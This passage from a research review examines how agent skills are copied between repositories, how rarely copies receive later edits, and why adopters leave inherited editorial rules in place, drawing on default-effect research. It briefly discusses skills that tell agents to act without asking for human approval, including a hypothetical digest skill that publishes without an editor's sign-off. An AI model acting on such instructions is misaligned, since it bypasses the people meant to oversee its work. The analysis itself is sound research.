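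The share of exact copies depends heavily on where researchers look. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* found 14.6% in an earlier collection from SkillsMP, while Jia and colleagues found only 0.52% in their June collection from the same catalogue. Removing identical files before listing them could produce such a gap, but this explanation is a guess. The 50.5% therefore applies to files on GitHub, and someone browsing a catalogue may find far fewer exact duplicates.

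### Copies that someone has changed

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so it misses a copy with an added comma. For *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu and colleagues built a detector that compares the header, prose and code of two skills separately, then combines the results into a probability that the skills are related. They distinguish four kinds of copy. In each example below, GitHub's records confirm that the later skill derives from the earlier one.

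| Kind of copy | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim (similarity of at least 0.90 in every part) | Header, prose and code | davila7's copy of Anthropic's `docx` skill has the same 20,056 characters |
| Relabelled | Everything except details such as names or categories | davepoon's copy of ComposioHQ's `slack-gif-creator` adds one category line to a file of 17,056 characters |
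| Partly edited | The main workflow | danielmiessler's copy of ComposioHQ's `xlsx` keeps the workflow and adds about 2,700 characters |
| Restructured | The purpose and some of the text | Dokhacgiakhoa's copy of zebbern's `idor-testing`, a security-testing skill, moves 26 blocks of code into 24 linked files |

An edit can bring in a second author's choices. In the `xlsx` copy, one of the new lines has the agent read another skill, which contains the copier's own general set-up. The restructured copy still names zebbern as author, although the two main files have no code in common.

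The detector found 1.06 million related pairs among 137,470 skills, and 95.3% of the pairs were between different authors. Of all the skills, 66.8% belonged to at least one pair. This share is a better measure of how common copying is than the number of pairs, because a group of 100 matching skills produces 4,950 pairs even if people made only 99 copies.

Some of the pairs are probably mistakes. On a test set of 300 pairs, about 98% of those the detector flagged at its strictest setting were real copies. But half of the test pairs were copies, whereas nearly all of the roughly five billion pairs the detector scored in the full collection were presumably unrelated. If it wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would produce about 500,000 false pairs, almost half the total. Most of these would be pairs of skills by different authors, so they would also raise the 95.3%. When the researchers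 grouped skills through chains of similar pairs, one group contained 61,651 skills, 45% of the collection, which can't all be versions of the same thing.

Zhu and colleagues warn that similarity doesn't prove copying, since two people may write similar skills for the same job. It also doesn't show which skill came first.

Some of the duplication comes from accounts that collect and republish other people's skills, sometimes under new names. But even with the ten largest accounts excluded, 56.1% of the remaining skills belonged to a related pair, so copying seems to be common among ordinary users too.

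A related skill doesn't necessarily contain the same rule. Zhu and colleagues also started from 938 skills with certain kinds of security-relevant code and followed their links to related skills. Only 16% of the 16,587 links led to a skill with the same kind of code. Editorial rules might carry over more or less often, but researchers would have to check each copy for the rule itself to find out.

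A rule can also survive copying after its wording has changed. *SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how skills operate as well as their wording and code. It records what triggers a skill, the order of its steps, and the tools and files it uses. A copier can paraphrase the instructions and rewrite the scripts fairly easily, but changing the procedure too would take almost as much work as writing a new skill.

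A German user who translated the digest skill might keep its procedure of scoring each story, dropping the low scorers and leading with the highest. The two files would have almost no sentences in common, but the agent would select news by the first author's method. *SkillTrace* could probably detect the copying. But it removes specific names and example values before it compares procedures, so it might miss that the translator had swapped the weight for people affected with the weight for conflict, which drops the burst pipe story from the digest.

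### Tracing copies back in time

To find out who had a skill first, researchers need dates. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (October 2026) took them from the change history of the files in *GitSkills*. The paper dates each adoption by the first commit (a saved set of changes) in which the skill appears in a repository. If the repository was created after that commit, the paper uses the repository's creation date instead, because a project can carry over history from an older one. Seddik excluded GitHub forks, which are linked copies of whole repositories, and files from before October 2025, leaving 2,193,119 dated adoptions.

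Dates alone don't show where a copy came from, so Seddik used a rule to infer the source. The rule applies only when a single commit adds at least ten skills. Seddik counted an earlier adopter as the source if that adopter already had at least half of the added skills that existed elsewhere.

Suppose a repository adds 40 skills at once, and 30 of them already exist elsewhere. One catalogue held 20 of those 30 before that day. Under the rule, the catalogue counts as the source of those 20, and the other ten count as individual adoptions without a known source. The catalogue would still count as the source of all 20 even if the new owner had taken one of them, say the digest skill, directly from its author.

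Seddik found that repositories acquire skills in batches far more often than one at a time. For batches of fewer than 100 files, Seddik used a statistical model to estimate what makes a repository likely to become a source. The logarithm of a repository's past copies had a coefficient of 1.64. With natural logarithms, a repository with twice as many past copies as an otherwise equal one is about three times as likely to be the next source (2^1.64 ≈ 3.1). The advantage was weaker for single skills, where a skill with twice as many adopters gained less than twice as many new ones. Both results held under all nine versions of the rule's thresholds that Seddik tried.

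A skill's spread therefore depends more on the catalogue it belongs to than on its own appeal. Someone who copies a catalogue of 200 skills to get the one for spreadsheets also gets the digest skill, with its rule on naming suspects. Their agent may later load a skill they don't know they have.

A few repositories, and not the famous ones, account for almost all the copying that the rule can trace. A repository's GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, are almost unrelated to how often others copy from it. Ranking repositories by past copies identified four times as many later copies as ranking them by stars. Most of the top sources without stars were ordinary projects that happened to hold many skills, rather than formal catalogues.

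Seddik used this concentration to test where reviewing "high-risk" skills would help most. These are skills that include programs, approve tools in advance or ask for risky actions. In a simulation based on data from before April 2026, removing them from the 100 repositories most likely to become sources prevented 14.9% of their later adoptions. Removing them from the 100 repositories with the most stars prevented 0.5%. Even a perfect choice of repositories made in hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter, since roughly half of the later adoptions involved new skills.

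### Twelve generations of one skill

Vercel's `web-design-guidelines` is the paper's main example of a long chain. It reached 972 adopters over 12 generations. The first generation copied from the earliest holder, and each later generation copied from the one before. At each step, someone could have changed the description, dropped the author's name or put the folder into a larger collection. The adopter count is far lower than the number of installations on skills.sh because it covers public repositories in the traced chain, while skills.sh counts uses of an install command, many of them presumably on private computers.

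To test how far the chain can be trusted, Seddik checked the method against 1,534 skill folders for which installation software had recorded the source and date.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one | 94.6% |
| The recorded source had the skill before the adopter did | 99.1% |
| The rule named the recorded source | 26.7% |

The dates and the order in which repositories acquired a skill are reliable, but the sources are not. In almost three quarters of cases, the rule picked a different repository from the one in the record, usually a catalogue that had held more of the same skills. If that rate applied to every link and the errors were independent, all the sources in a chain of three copies would be right only about 2% of the time. The figure of 12 generations therefore depends heavily on the rule, and another reasonable rule could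 produce a shorter or longer chain.

Seddik concludes that the measurements describe how skills are distributed, not who wrote them. Even a correctly named source is only the place where someone found the skill. The owner of a catalogue at the centre of the network may not have written any part of the files it passes on, so it would be wrong to credit or blame the owner for the choices in them. The study can support the claim that a few repositories spread most of the skills that people copy in batches, but not the claim that a few people write most of the rules.

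The network also leaves out much of the copying people do. A person who copies one skill by hand appears as an adopter without a source, and copies in private repositories don't appear at all.

### When the source changes

An author who corrects a skill can't count on the copies changing too. Seddik followed groups of repositories that held exactly the same version of a skill in a given week. When a group's version changed, every repository in it moved to the same new version only 11.1% of the time.

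If 99 of 100 repositories updated and one didn't, the change would count as inconsistent, so the 11.1% figure is not the share of copies that receive an update. After most changes, old and new versions exist side by side, or adopters have moved to different versions. Groups of copies with a single owner had 3.32 times the odds of changing together. Copies owned by several people almost never did.

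Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source, which is a closer estimate of the chance that a correction reaches an individual adopter. That rate is well below those reported for security fixes in copied code. Seddik writes that copies "almost never" change with their source, which is too strong for a rate of one in five. The 20.9% seems less certain than the 11.1%, because it depends on knowing which repository is the source, while the group comparison needs only the text and the dates.

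Revisions to an embedded choice therefore reach fewer copies than the original choice did. If the digest skill's author decided next year to stop naming people charged with minor offences, about four in five copies would keep the old rule, assuming they matched the average for skills.

Users can edit the skills they copy, but many copies show little sign of adaptation. A third of recent copies between agents' skill folders went from one company's agent to another's. Skills in the folders of agents other than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often mention tools that only Claude Code provides. If people leave in instructions that their agent can't carry out, they may also leave in a weight or a source ranking that works but doesn't suit them.

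In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied 1.53 million skills and found that 93.4% of edited copies kept the original's instructions about human approval unchanged. This is the closest measurement so far of how often people who adopt a skill also adopt a value judgment built into it.

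## What earlier reuse of code and prompts shows

Programmers were copying one another's work long before agent skills existed, and researchers have tracked that copying for much longer than they have tracked the copying of skills. Much of the copied material was working code, but some was closer to a skill, such as shared rules for coding style and written instructions for language models. These cases help show how often people keep track of where a copy came from and how often they change the parts that don't suit them.

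### Snippets from Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, many answers include a few lines of code that readers can paste into their own projects. The site's licence requires them to credit the source. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) searched public projects for Java snippets from the site and estimated that copiers had credited at most a quarter of them as required. In a preliminary survey of 122 developers, 49% said they had given no reference the last time they copied a snippet. Without a link to the original answer, a programmer who later has trouble with the code can't check whether someone has corrected the answer.

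Code is also copied from open-source projects into Stack Overflow answers. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018) traced 153 snippets in answers back to particular projects and found that 100 were out of date, ten of which had bugs. One answer from 2009 contained a function for displaying file sizes, taken from the Hadoop project. In 2013, Hadoop's programmers rewrote the function to remove a race condition, a fault that appears only when parts of a program run in a certain order. The answer still had the old version in October 2017. Anyone who pasted it into a project and tested it once would probably have seen it work.

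Some snippets were dangerous from the start. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) searched about 1.3 million Android apps for 1,161 insecure snippets from the site and concluded that copying had made these snippets a major problem for Android security.

All these figures describe programming before coding agents and may not hold today. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies that used data from the site and warned that the same experiment can lead to different conclusions at different times.

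### Whole files

In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled one in a thousand commits from a large archive of open-source history and found 690,500 cases where a file's exact content already existed in another project. Only 4.25% of these copies had a pointer to the source that a later maintainer could follow, and only 1.97% had one that also identified the version.

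The first figure is probably too low. The researchers classed 28.9% of the cases as coincidences or software-generated files, and excluding these and a few unclassifiable cases raises the share with a pointer to about 5.5%. One of the researchers also checked 50 cases that their software had marked as having no pointer and found pointers in six of them. If that rate held for the whole sample, the true share would be around 15%, and most copies would still have no record of their source.

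He and colleagues also followed 17,314 commits in which someone had copied a file with a known security flaw. They couldn't tell exactly how many copies the owners had repaired, so they give a range. The lower figure includes only copies that later received the source's exact fix, so it leaves out those that owners repaired in their own way. The upper figure includes every copy in which someone later replaced the flawed version, even if the edit had nothing to do with the flaw.

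| Kind of copy | Commits | Exact fix arrived | Flawed version replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside library stored inside a project | 15,163 | 44% | 83% |
| Copy that the owner tries to keep in step with its source | 1,751 | 71% | 86% |
| All, including other kinds | 17,314 | 47% | 84% |

Even the lowest of these rates is about twice the 20.9% of skill copies that picked up a later edit to their source. But the comparison is unfair to skills, because security fixes are more urgent than most edits and skill copies have had less time to update. The median repair took 640 days, which is longer than the skill format has existed.

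Some repairs took far longer. PointCloudLibrary, a library for working with 3D data, contained code copied from the compression library zlib, and a flaw reported in 2016 stayed in the copy for nearly nine years. Security scanners compare a project's declared dependencies, the outside packages its developers list, with known flaws. The copied code wasn't declared, so no scanner could connect it to the reported flaw.

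Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, examined 57,341 pairs of projects in which one had copied at least ten files from the other. Declared dependencies revealed the connection in only 2.43% of them. The sample contained only pairs whose licences made a legal conflict likely, so the figure may differ for copying in general. The low figure is also less surprising given that someone who pastes in a file has no need to declare the package it came from.

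An outdated copy may be deliberate. When He and colleagues studied why people had stored outside libraries in their projects, they found that about 70% of the copies with a clear reason were there because the original was broken, slow to change or unresponsive. A newsroom that keeps an old rule on naming suspects may likewise have considered the new one and rejected it. But such reasons are rarely recorded. Only 3,912 of the 690,500 cases had an explanation clear enough for the researchers to use.

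### Presets for coding style

A linter is a program that checks code for likely mistakes and departures from a chosen style. ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, had 236 rules in early 2017, of which 81 concerned style. It switched none of them on by default, so each project had to choose its own rules or adopt a preset, a selection that someone else had published.

A preset is a collection of opinions about code style. JavaScript programs generally run with or without semicolons, but the web development guide SurviveJS calls one popular preset, Standard, "a bit controversial" because it leaves them out. The guide also mentions a variant called Semistandard that puts them back.

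Tómasdóttir, Aniche and van Deursen (2020), in *The Adoption of JavaScript Linters in Practice*, analysed the ESLint settings of 9,548 projects and found that 67.2% used a preset. Five presets accounted for about two thirds of all uses. Two of these came from Airbnb, the holiday rental company, and together made up about a quarter of all uses, so one firm's house style applied in well over a thousand projects.

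Of the projects with a preset, 30% set no rules of their own, but 53% switched off at least one rule. They most often switched off style rules, which developers in the study described as matters of opinion.

Linters probably encourage such changes because they report each breach of a rule, so developers keep running into the rules that don't suit them. One developer told Tómasdóttir and colleagues that he usually turned on a known preset, waited to see "how much pain it causes", and then switched off the rules that weren't worth the effort. He could do that with one line in a settings file and keep the rest of the preset. An agent doesn't normally report that it has applied rule 5 of the digest skill. An adopter who objects to that rule has to notice its effect, find the sentence and rewrite it.

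The researchers interviewed only developers whose projects had some settings of their own, so the interviews don't explain why the other 30% used a preset unchanged. In the wider survey, 82% agreed that linters save time discussing style, but only 10.4% said they didn't care what the rules were as long as they were consistent. Most developers therefore seem to have preferences about the rules, even if they would rather not argue about them.

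Developers can use similar settings without sharing an opinion. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (2026) concludes that Python projects largely agree on how to configure their linters. Their developers may want the same things, or many of them may have started from the same configuration file.

### Rules and prompts for language models

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, lets developers save standing instructions for the assistant in files called rules. Rules closely resemble skills, and people copy parts of them. Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied the rules in 401 public repositories and found that 28.7% of the lines were exact duplicates. A few repositories with a lot of copying raised this figure. When repositories that were complete duplicates of others were excluded, the average share of duplicate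 lines per repository was 16.3%, but in the top ten it was over 96%.

As with whole skills, some of these lines may match by chance, and the count misses any that someone copied and reworded. The share of duplicates was higher among instructions about the model's own behaviour, perhaps because these fit almost any project.

Jiang and Nam manually traced some of the lines to software documentation, similar projects and public collections of templates. One project had copied the rule "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication" from others that used the same tools. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether duplicated code does harm, so the rule reflects a choice, even though it sounds like plain good practice. Projects pass it on without mentioning the disagreement.

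Of the 374 repositories that kept their rules in the recommended folder, 281 had later changed them. But those changes may not have involved the copied lines, and Jiang and Nam didn't test how any of the rules affect the assistant's work.

Developers who build a language model into their software often store its prompts in the program code, with blanks that the program fills in. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) reprints one such prompt, which includes a list of Google results and an instruction to find a link to a data set from "a reputable website". That instruction sets a rule about which sources to trust for everyone who uses the program. Users won't see the rule unless they read the code, and the prompt leaves the meaning of "reputable" up to the model.

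Other people publish standalone prompts in collections that anyone can copy from. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,800 prompts in 92 repositories and found that 10.1% were exact duplicates. Of the 67 repositories that were general collections, only five credited any authors, and those credits were hard to confirm. GitHub offers automatic checks that can stop faulty code from entering a project, but the researchers point out that it has nothing comparable for prompts.

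### Collections for researchers and journalists

Some institutions have a person check what goes into a collection. Anyone at Harvard can contribute to its shared repository of skills for researchers, but a maintainer has to approve each pull request, or proposed change, before it takes effect. Each skill needs a file of instructions for the agent and a separate description for people.

That description, which covers what the skill does and how to use it, improves on a bare SKILL.md, but contributors don't have to explain their judgments. The university's guide also suggests having Claude write the description from the instructions. Claude can summarise the steps, but it can't know why the author chose them unless the author has written that down. For example, if the author of the repository's paper-reviewing skill cares more about sound methods than about new ideas, a researcher who reads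 the description may learn that the skill checks both, but not why methods come first.

*Journalism AI Skills* is an open collection for newsrooms that includes a fact-checking skill and one for online investigations. Anyone can propose a skill by testing it with their own AI assistant and opening a pull request with a brief description. Whoever runs the repository decides whether to accept it. The required header lists an author and a version, which most public skills lack. Neither the header nor the submission steps include a place for the author's reasons.

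The collection's front page encourages journalists to share "because we compete on journalism, not on tooling." That distinction works well for a skill that builds scrolling graphics. A fact-checking skill is harder to classify, because a rule about which sources can settle a claim is part of the journalism.

Review may help keep copied files up to date as well as improve their quality. In the study by He and colleagues, copies that had gone through a pull request were a median of two days behind their source, compared with 175 days for the rest. However, fewer than 5% of the copies had a pull request, and projects that review changes are probably better maintained in other ways too.

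### Skills made from other material

Other collections contain skills that are not based on experience with the task. Odell (2026), in *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab*, describes a collection of more than 50 skills, all reformatted text from a popular website about software architecture. An agent will tend to follow advice that the website's readers were free to ignore.

The first commit of another large collection accidentally included a file with instructions for Claude Code to generate eight categories of skills over twelve weeks. Odell believes that such generation is common, since nobody could write 200 skills by hand in a weekend, and argues that publishers do it because large collections attract more stars and attention. This is one developer's reading of the repositories he looked at, and he gives no count.

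Jiang and Nam found signs of the same practice in Cursor rules. Some files still contained a chatbot's conversational opening, such as "Okay, I can help you", which suggests that nobody had edited the text closely before adding it to the project.

Odell considers most generated skills useless rather than harmful, because they give a model information it already has. When he removed one popular collection and repeated his tasks, the output was identical. But he allows that a skill can make a model apply information it has but doesn't usually use.

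A generated skill may matter more for embedded choices than his test suggests. If a model writes a news digest skill and picks the weights itself, no editor chose those numbers, so there is no editorial reasoning behind them for an adopter to find. Like other instructions that match a model's habits, the weights may matter only once an adopter switches to a different model. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

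### Where the comparison fails

Copied code that is wrong for its new setting usually fails visibly. The program doesn't start, or a test that used to pass fails. A misplaced editorial rule, such as the digest skill's naming rule in Leipzig, is harder to notice because the digest still reads fluently.

Security flaws are a closer match, because code that contains one can run for years without any sign of trouble. But programmers can usually agree on what counts as a flaw or a fix, and public lists record both, so He and colleagues could count how many copies had received a fix. There is no such list for editorial rules. If a skill's author changes it to stop naming people charged with minor crimes, researchers can count how many copies make the same change, but they can't treat the other copies as unfixed.

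One important advantage of skills over code is that their instructions are written in plain language. Only a programmer could have spotted the race condition in Hadoop's function, but any editor can understand and argue with "Name anyone charged with a crime", and editors are the people best qualified to judge it. This advantage doesn't extend to rules inside a skill's scripts, and instructions in plain language can still be hard to read. Li, Masri and colleagues found that 80.1% of the prompts they examined scored as fairly difficult or worse on a standard readability formula, although such formulas suit ordinary prose better than lists of instructions.

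An editor can also correct a skill without help, by rewriting a sentence. When a programmer changes one line of a copied function and breaks another part of the program, the programmer often gets an error message. An editor gets no such warning after rewriting the naming rule but forgetting the worked example below it, which still names a suspect.

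## Why adopters leave inherited choices in place

Most people who copy a skill into a project leave the text alone, even though they could rewrite a rule they dislike in a minute. Gao and colleagues measured this most directly, by collecting 18,463 skills with at least 20 installations from skills.sh and looking for copies among 23,199 skills that developers kept in their own GitHub projects. They excluded forks, projects with fewer than ten stars and repositories that mainly collect skills, so most of the copies should belong to people who meant to use them.

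To link a copy to its source, they looked for a registry skill with the same name and compared the two texts:

similarity = 2*L* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the texts in characters, and *L* is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1. The researchers accepted any pair that scored at least 0.1, a low threshold, but when two researchers checked 30 pairs that scored between 0.1 and 0.3, they judged 28 to be real copies.

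Excluding skills unrelated to software engineering left 2,462 copies. Of these, 1,841 (75%) were near-verbatim (similarity of at least 0.99) when they entered the project. The true share is probably lower, because the method misses copies that someone renamed or heavily rewrote.

A near-verbatim copy can still contain a changed editorial choice. In a 7,000-character file, a similarity score of 0.99 allows about 70 characters to differ, and swapping the digest skill's first two weights changes only two.

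By 4 May 2026, 1,295 of the copies (53%) had not been changed since adoption. Anthropic had released the format less than seven months earlier, so these copies had gone unchanged for a few months at most. Among skills without a known source, which developers had mostly written themselves, only 39% stayed unchanged.

The paper doesn't give the overlap between the 75% and the 53%, but the totals imply that between 674 and 1,295 copies (27% to 53%) were near-verbatim at the start and unchanged afterwards. For 40% of the unchanged copies, the source changed after adoption, so some owners were keeping text that its author had since revised.

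### Which instructions people edit

Gao and colleagues also read 188 of the 621 copies that adopters had altered on entry, and recorded what was different.

| What the adopter changed | Share of the 188 altered copies |
|---|---|
| How to do the task (steps, tools, outputs) | 56.9% |
| Layout and wording | 55.9% |
| Background knowledge and bundled files | 46.3% |
| Details in the header | 40.4% |
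| Rules of conduct | 30.9% |
| Compatibility with other software | 26.6% |

Among the altered copies, 16.5% changed strict requirements or prohibitions, and 21.8% changed softer recommendations. The paper describes such rules of conduct as "largely stable", which is fair for the copies as a whole but not for the altered ones. If the 188 are typical of the 621, about 8% of all 2,462 copies entered a project with a changed rule of conduct.

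Adopters rarely changed the instructions for interacting with users or handling failures. Only three of the 188 copies had changes to how the agent interacts with the user, such as when it must ask for confirmation, and 11 had changes to what it does when a step fails. These instructions are common in skills, so scarcity doesn't explain the low numbers. If the digest skill included an instruction to publish without asking an editor, that instruction would probably remain even in a copy whose owner had rewritten other parts. Sanko and Tian's finding on approval instructions is consistent with this.

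Licences and authors' names were the only content that adopters frequently deleted, but only 33 of the 188 altered copies (17.6%) changed any such details, which would be about 4% of all copies. Only 16% of the registry skills declared a licence, though, so many adopters had none to delete. Someone who removes an author's name must have opened the file, or had an agent do it, but may still have left every rule in the body unchanged.

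### What studies of edited skills add

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, conclude that a published skill is "rarely adopted as is". They sampled different things from Gao and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues started with 67,264 public forks of six popular skill repositories. They dropped about 90% of these because the owners had added nothing after the fork's first five minutes. Further filtering left 1,126 edited versions, equivalent to less than 2% of the forks. Many people fork a repository only to bookmark it, so that percentage isn't the share of users who edit. The study shows what people change when they edit a skill, but it can't show how often they leave one alone.

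Some adopters clearly disagreed with the author. Of the edited versions, 14.6% added a strict rule and 9.2% weakened or removed one. But these changes affected few skills. The added rules appeared in about 4% of the skills in the sample, and 62% of the edited versions came from a single repository, obra/superpowers. Only 3.4% of the edited versions added the owner's personal preferences or defaults.

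The reasons for these edits are hard to determine. Wu and colleagues compared commit messages with the changes made in 277 cases and found that most messages stated a goal, such as adding a feature, but not why it was needed. Reasons for leaving a line unedited are even harder to find, because commit messages describe changes.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, followed 84,200 skills on GitHub. In the most actively edited ones, 18.6% of the changes were to the steps of the task itself, 7.1% to instructions for recovering from failures, and 4.7% to instructions for checking results. Only 35% of the skills contained checking steps, which may explain part of the gap. The study included only skills with more than three commits, so it doesn't describe skills that nobody maintains.

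Adopters may also leave a choice in place because its problems appear late. When a skill in this study changed more than once, the next change followed within a week in 83% of cases. Huang and colleagues think developers adjust a skill soon after first using it and then leave it. A problem that shows up on the first day, such as a wrong file path, has a good chance of being fixed. The digest's omission of dropped charges would cause trouble only months later, when the owner may no longer be watching the file.

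In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 7,959 skill files and found a later version for 40% of them. This is a minimum, because they counted a file as unrevised if they couldn't download its repository in time. At least 55% of the revised skills had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. But 37.6% of the revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or a bot, so an edited rule may not reflect a person's decision.

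Wang and colleagues also found that removing a rule that named a specific command or file lowered the models' compliance with it by 27 to 33 percentage points. So adopters' reason for leaving a rule in place generally can't be that editing has no effect.

People leave faults in place as well as choices. Hong and colleagues traced 142 skill files through all their versions and found that departures from recommended practice seldom disappeared. Some owners may have disagreed with the recommendations. Still, if owners fix faults this rarely, an unchanged rule is weak evidence that its owner agrees with it.

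### What research on defaults has found

Psychologists and economists have studied similar behaviour for decades. They call it the default effect, meaning that people are more likely to end up with an option when it is the default. The best-known example is Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 study of organ donation, which asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. The share who agreed to be donors was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. Changing the answer took only one mouse click, so effort explains little of the difference.

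Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting where they had to sign up, compared with 86% to nearly 100% where they had to opt out. But the opt-out figures include everyone who hadn't objected, even people who had never thought about it. Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for other country differences, the researchers estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules. A later field review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many. Like the opt-out figures, a count of unchanged skills doesn't distinguish adopters who agree with the inherited choices from those who simply haven't changed them.

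*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In studies of yes-or-no choices, people chose an option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default. The results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect and two found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The average is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a default will work in a new setting such as skills.

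Published averages can also be too high if journals prefer studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Adding estimates for those studies raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers caution that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

In 2022, researchers argued over the same problem for nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a different correction for publication bias and put the average at 0.04. The gap shows how much an average can depend on the correction method. The lower figure doesn't show that defaults are useless, because it also covers reminders, labels and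 other nudges.

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because they observe real choices. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied why people stay with Google. According to Tech Brew (2025), more than 2,000 people took part over two weeks. The researchers treated groups of Google users differently:

| What the researchers did | What happened |
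|---|---|
| Required users to choose a search engine | Bing's market share barely rose |
| Paid users to try Bing | Their opinion of Bing improved, and many wanted to keep it |
| Made Bing the default | Many didn't switch back to Google |

The first result suggests that people use Google partly because they prefer it. The other two show that many users stayed with whichever engine they had, and that some changed their minds after trying the alternative. In a summary for ProMarket, the researchers conclude that Google is better, but by less than people think.

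### Effort, implied advice and ownership

Jachimowicz and colleagues examined three proposed causes of default effects. Changing a default takes effort. People may also read a default as advice from whoever set it, or treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Few studies had measured these causes, so two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design was likely to involve them. They scored effort and implied advice from 0 to 2, and ownership as 0 or 1. Each extra point for implied advice was associated with a default effect 0.32 standard deviations larger, and ownership with one 0.31 larger. Going from 0 to 2 on implied advice would therefore add 0.64, nearly as much as the average effect. Effort made no detectable difference, but the studies hardly varied in how hard it was to switch. The evidence for ownership was weaker in a stricter analysis.

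All three could apply to skills. Changing a sentence takes little effort, but finding the right one can take much more. *SkillLens* (2026) interviewed five people who create or update skills and found that they struggled less with editing than with working out which errors and which skills deserved attention. A rule that causes no visible error may never get that attention.

People are probably swayed more by the advice implied in a skill's defaults than in a donor form's, since they install skills partly to get an expert's judgment. As *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* notes, users may be unable to check a skill's results, so deferring to the author can be sensible. Adopters may also keep inherited choices because they see the skill as their own once its folder sits in their project, particularly if the author's name is gone, but nobody appears to have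 tested this.

Time pressure can strengthen a default. *The Limits of Defaults*, a 2021 paper by White and colleagues, reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. Someone who installs a skill in the middle of a task is closer to the hurried participants. But extra time helps only if the adopter uses it to examine the inherited rule.

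### What an unchanged rule could mean

Suppose a newsroom installs the digest skill and keeps its rule "Name anyone charged with a crime" for a year. The editors may agree with the rule, trust its author, lack the time to change it, or not know it exists. The file would look the same in every case, but we would expect the editors to behave differently depending on the reason.

| Explanation | Prediction | Possible test |
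|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Editors would write much the same rule themselves | Ask for their policy before they see the skill |
| Trust in the author | They would also accept the opposite rule from that author, but not from a stranger | Put different authors' names on the same file |
| Lack of time | They object to the rule when asked, and change it if that takes one step | Offer a simple switch |
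| Nobody read it | They can't say what the rule is, and would keep one they strongly oppose | Record who opens the file, then ask what it contains |

More than one can be true at once. An editor may skip the file precisely because a respected colleague wrote it.

An experiment could first measure how many adopters keep whatever they receive. Researchers would give half the newsrooms the digest skill with the naming rule and half a version that forbids naming. Suppose a share *a* of newsrooms makes its own decision and the rest keep the rule in the file. If a share *p* of the deciding newsrooms favours naming, then:

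- with the naming rule, the share that names suspects is *ap* + (1 − *a*)
- with the opposite rule, the share that names suspects is *ap*

Subtracting one rate from the other gives 1 − *a*, the share of newsrooms that keep whichever rule they are given. If 92% of newsrooms in one group named suspects and 12% in the other did, 80% would be keeping whatever the file contained. Of the 20% that decided for themselves, 60% would favour naming.

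The same calculation for Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment gives 40% who kept the default and 60% who decided for themselves, with 70% of the deciders in favour of donating. But 79% of the people without a default agreed to donate. The gap between 70% and 79% could be chance, since the sample was small, or the model may be too simple, since it assumes that a default never sways anyone who actively decides. The model also can't show whether people kept a rule out of trust, lack of time or ignorance, which would take the tests in the table.

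No published study of skills has run such an experiment, but some evidence counts against agreement as the main explanation. Seddik found that repositories mostly acquire skills in batches, and someone who adds 200 skills at once probably hasn't considered every rule in them. Many copies also mention tools that the adopter's agent doesn't have, and nobody would keep those mentions on purpose.

Some adopters presumably leave inherited rules of conduct in place because they agree with them. People who edit skills do sometimes change such rules, so at least some editors read them. They might reject more rules if agents drew attention to them the way linters do.

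Reading the file carefully may not be enough either. *SkillAudit* (2026) divides the decision to install a skill into questions of usefulness, cost and safety. Destefanis advises people to read a stranger's skill in full and check that it matches its stated purpose. The naming rule would pass all these checks, since it costs nothing to run, doesn't put anyone's computer at risk and suits a news digest. An adopter could follow both sets of advice without asking whether the newsroom wants to name suspects.

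### When the alternative is invisible

A skill often presents one option as the way to do the task. The digest's formula, for example, doesn't list the criteria it leaves out, and an adopter who has never worked in news may not realise that selecting stories involves a choice. By contrast, a donor form makes it clear that people can say yes or no, and someone who uses Google has usually heard of another search engine.

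Research on defaults could therefore underestimate how often people keep the choices embedded in a skill. Implied advice and a sense of ownership affect people who are comparing options. An adopter who doesn't know there is an alternative would keep the rule even if it came from a stranger and took one click to change.

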